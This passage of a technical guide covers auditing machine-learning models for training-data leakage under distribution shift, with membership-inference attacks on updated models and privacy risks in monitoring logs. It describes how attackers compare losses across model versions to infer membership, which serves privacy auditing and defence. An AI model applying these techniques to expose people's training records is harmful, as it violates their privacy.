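The corrections need overlap, meaning that records like the members also occur among the non-members. Cebere and colleagues prove that without any overlap, no valid audit can detect every leak.

Suppose the regulator's members are all applications from before 2024 and its non-members are all later ones. Consider two training procedures:

- Procedure A always produces a model that answers "yes" to applications from before 2024 and "no" to later ones, whatever the training data.
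- Procedure B does the same, except that its model also answers "yes" to any later application in its training data.

Model A reveals nothing about its training data, while model B can reveal with certainty whether the lender trained it on a later application. If the lender trained only on older applications, the two models answer every query identically. A valid audit must rarely flag A as leaking, so in this case it must rarely flag B either.

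The proof covers only populations that don't overlap at all, so an audit may still be possible under milder shifts. In practice, though, the method also fails when the populations are nearly separate. With Enron emails as members and emails from a spam-research collection as non-members, a classifier told the two apart with an AUROC of about 0.98. The corrected bound was zero, while the uncorrected audit would have indicated a strong leak.

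### Predicting the missing scores

Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, try to reconstruct the data that the auditor lacks. They estimate how non-members from the training distribution would have scored, then subtract an allowance for error:

1. Turn every record into a list of numbers with a separate pretrained model.
2. Using the drifted non-members, learn to predict a record's attack score from those numbers.
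3. Apply the prediction to the features of members, to estimate what similar non-members would have scored.
4. Compare the members' real scores with these estimates to get a provisional bound on μ.
5. Estimate how much the prediction has inflated that bound, and subtract the result.

The third step must also reproduce the natural spread of scores. One version, residual transport, carries over each non-member's prediction error. If a new applicant has a predicted score of 0.4 and an actual score of 0.5, the error is 0.1. Adding that to a prediction of 0.7 for an old applicant's features gives an estimated score of 0.8. Quantile transport carries over the percentile instead, so the spread can differ between kinds of applicant.

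In the fifth step, the method sorts the drifted non-members by their similarity to the members. It learns from the least similar ones, predicts the scores of the most similar ones and compares the resulting audit with one that uses their actual scores. Repeating this with groups that are closer together or farther apart shows how the error grows with distance. If the provisional bound is 0.9 and the estimated error at the members' distance is 0.3, the final bound is 0.6.

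In the tests, the method mostly gave bounds a little below those from in-distribution non-members. For a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on research preprints from February 2023, with preprints from February 2026 as non-members, the method's two versions gave bounds of 1.37 and 1.39, compared with 1.49 for in-distribution non-members. On photographs with the strongest of five brightness changes, the uncorrected bound was 1.51, about twice the in-distribution bound of 0.76, while quantile transport gave a conservative bound of 0.42. The corrections from Cebere and colleagues often gave bounds near zero as the shifts grew.

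The tighter bounds depend on stronger assumptions. Non-members with the same features must have the same distribution of scores in both populations, and any error from violating this must be no worse than the errors in the practice runs. On two datasets, the first assumption failed in a way that inflates the bounds, because in-distribution non-members had higher attack scores than the method predicts. Without the final subtraction, some bounds were too high. The theorem also doesn't apply if the members are farther away than any distance in the practice runs, and its guarantee is relative to the audit that in-distribution data would have given, not the true μ.

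Yang and colleagues recommend running both versions and reporting the larger bound. Because either bound could be too high, this raises the chance of overstating the leak, so a cautious auditor should choose one version in advance or use a higher confidence level for each.

### Exposure changes when the model changes

Updating a model can change what it reveals about its training data, and anyone who saved the old model's outputs can compare them with the new ones. While the model is frozen, new applicants can't change what it reveals about that data.

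Two averages can together reveal a person's income even if neither does so alone. If the lender reports that its 1,000 borrowers have a mean income of $50,000, and then that its 1,001 borrowers have a mean of $50,050, anyone who sees both reports can calculate that the new borrower earns 1,001 × 50,050 − 1,000 × 50,000 = $100,050.

*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, by Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, applies the same idea to classifiers. The attacker calculates a record's loss under the old and new models and guesses that the record was in the update's training data if the loss fell sharply. The attacker can measure the drop as the difference or the ratio of the two losses. On small images of clothing, comparing the two models raised the attack's accuracy from 52 to 79 percent.

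Jagielski and colleagues also tested whether distribution shift makes model updates reveal more about the data used in them. They trained a model on 5,000 images to tell animals from vehicles, then updated it with 50 images that included new kinds of each. The hard shift replaced cats with birds and aeroplanes with cars, while the easy one replaced cats with dogs and cars with trucks. The non-members came from the same shifted distribution as the update, so the attacker could not tell members from non-members by the shift alone. The table shows the accuracy of the ratio attack, where guessing scores 50 percent.

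| Shift | Update method | Mild | Medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | New images only | 56% | 63% | 69% |
| Hard | All images | 60% | 59% | 67% |
| Easy | New images only | 69% | 58% | 56% |
| Easy | All images | 61% | 57% | 60% |

The update revealed more when the hard shift was stronger, but not when the easy shift was. Even an attack with low accuracy can seriously expose a few records. After the full easy shift with new images only, one version of the attack found just 19 percent of members, but 94 percent of its "member" guesses were right.

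The update method also affects exposure. Retraining on all the data usually exposed a small update less than training on the new records alone. For larger updates it could expose them more, and the size at which this changed depended on the dataset.

In *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) prove for simple averages that an attacker who sees every release is more powerful than one who sees only the last. They use this result to improve audits by inserting a canary, a record planted as a test, at a chosen update. An operator who controls training can do the same and avoid the problem of drifted non-members. *Timing is Everything* (2026) points out that such attacks assume updates only add records, but real updates may also delete them.

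### Attack success and training accuracy

In *Privacy Drift*, Ahamed, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) use the title term for how a model's vulnerability to privacy attacks changes as training continues. They divided a photograph collection into four parts with the same 20 broad classes but different mixes of subclasses, then trained a model on one part after another. Across eight orders of the parts, the attack's AUROC rose and fell with training accuracy, even when test accuracy moved differently.

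An operator who watches only test accuracy could therefore miss a change in exposure. But the study shows a correlation on one dataset, and drift may explain part of it. One of the study's two test sets always covered all four parts, including those the model had not yet seen. If the attack's non-members came from that set, their unfamiliar subclasses would have made them easier to recognise. The correlation also held with the other test set, which grew to match the training data, so drift is less likely to be the whole explanation.

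### How serious the threat is

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that these attacks are a weak threat to classifiers in realistic conditions. They reviewed 13 well-known attacks on 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Besides asking whether membership would reveal anything sensitive, they set four conditions for an attack to count as effective:

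- The target's accuracy is at most 10 points higher on training data than on test data. Ten of the 37 combinations with enough information met this.
- The target's accuracy is within 5 percent of the best available. Twelve of 50 met this.
- At least 95 percent of "member" guesses are right when only one candidate in ten is a member. Sixteen of 61 met this.
- The attack is affordable. Eight of the 13 attacks had a high computing cost.

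No combination met all four conditions. The third is hard to meet because non-members usually far outnumber members. One attack found 7.3 percent of members while wrongly labeling 0.1 percent of non-members as members. With equal numbers of each, 98.6 percent of its "member" guesses would be right. If only one candidate in ten is a member, that falls to 89 percent (0.73 / (0.73 + 0.09)).

They also describe a paradox in which an attacker can't be sure that a matching record belongs to the target if the training data cover only part of a population, but membership is already known if the data cover everyone.

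The review gives good reason not to treat a high attack score on an overfitted research model as a measure of real danger, but it is weaker evidence that a particular model is safe. Some combinations failed to meet its conditions only because the original papers omitted the necessary figures. One attack on handwritten digits failed only because it needed 50 extra models, but training 50 copies of a lender's small classifier might take little compute. The review also excludes attacks that compare successive versions of a model, and generative models, which Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge can memorise and leak training data.

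### The monitor's own records

A shift monitor can create a privacy risk that the model doesn't have. Several of the attacks in that review need only a model's confidence, entropy or loss, all of which a monitor may store. Someone who steals a log of full probability vectors could run these attacks without querying the model. If the log also contains the applications, the thief doesn't need to infer anything. Defences that add noise to the model's answers, such as DynaNoise, don't protect values that the monitor saved before the noise was added.

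The lender can reduce the risk by storing less. An entropy monitor can work from daily counts of scores in fixed bands, with no applications attached. Measuring error requires a link between each prediction and the eventual outcome, but the lender can keep that link in a restricted system and delete it once the loan ends. Audits require a list of training records, which needs the same protection.

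Language models are harder to monitor this way because the input is free text. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Microsoft uses in an office suite with hundreds of millions of users. A language model inside the protected production environment describes each request under 17 headings, such as intent, formality and subject. Software adds four more, including language and length, and only these descriptions leave the environment.

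The system compares the mix of descriptions in live traffic with the mix in a test set. To get the alignment score for each heading, it divides the distance between the two distributions by the average distance after random shuffling, then subtracts the result from one. A distance of 0.1 and a shuffled average of 0.5 give a score of 0.8. For requests to create spreadsheets, Microsoft's hand-made test set scored 0.28 overall, while a synthetic set built from the descriptions scored 0.92. A judge model gave the product an average accuracy score of 4.29 out of 5 on the hand-made set and 3.71 on the synthetic set, so the hand-made set had probably made the product look better than it was.

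Levit and colleagues give no formal privacy guarantee for the descriptions. A rare combination, such as an uncommon language with an unusual subject, might still identify someone. Releasing only totals and merging small groups would reduce this risk. The descriptions track what people ask for, not whether the answers are right, so the system complements the output signals but can't replace them.

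### What to measure and when

The operator can plan privacy tests around changes to the model and shift tests around the arrival of data.

| Time | Privacy | Shift and performance |
|---|---|---|
| At release | Audit with randomly held-out records. Record the bound on μ, the share of members found at a low false positive rate, and the gap between training and test accuracy. | Save reference scores for entropy, confidence and flip rate. |
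| Between updates | Repeat the audit only if a stronger attack appears, the model adapts itself to live data, or its interface begins to return more detail. Delete old logs on schedule. | Test each live window. Measure error as labels arrive. |
| Before an update | Randomly hold out some of the new records, and plant canaries if possible. | Check that the pipeline is sound and the new labels are reliable. |
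| After an update | Audit old and new training records separately, each against held-out records from the same period. Run an attack that compares the old and new versions. | Collect new reference scores and reset the alarm thresholds. |
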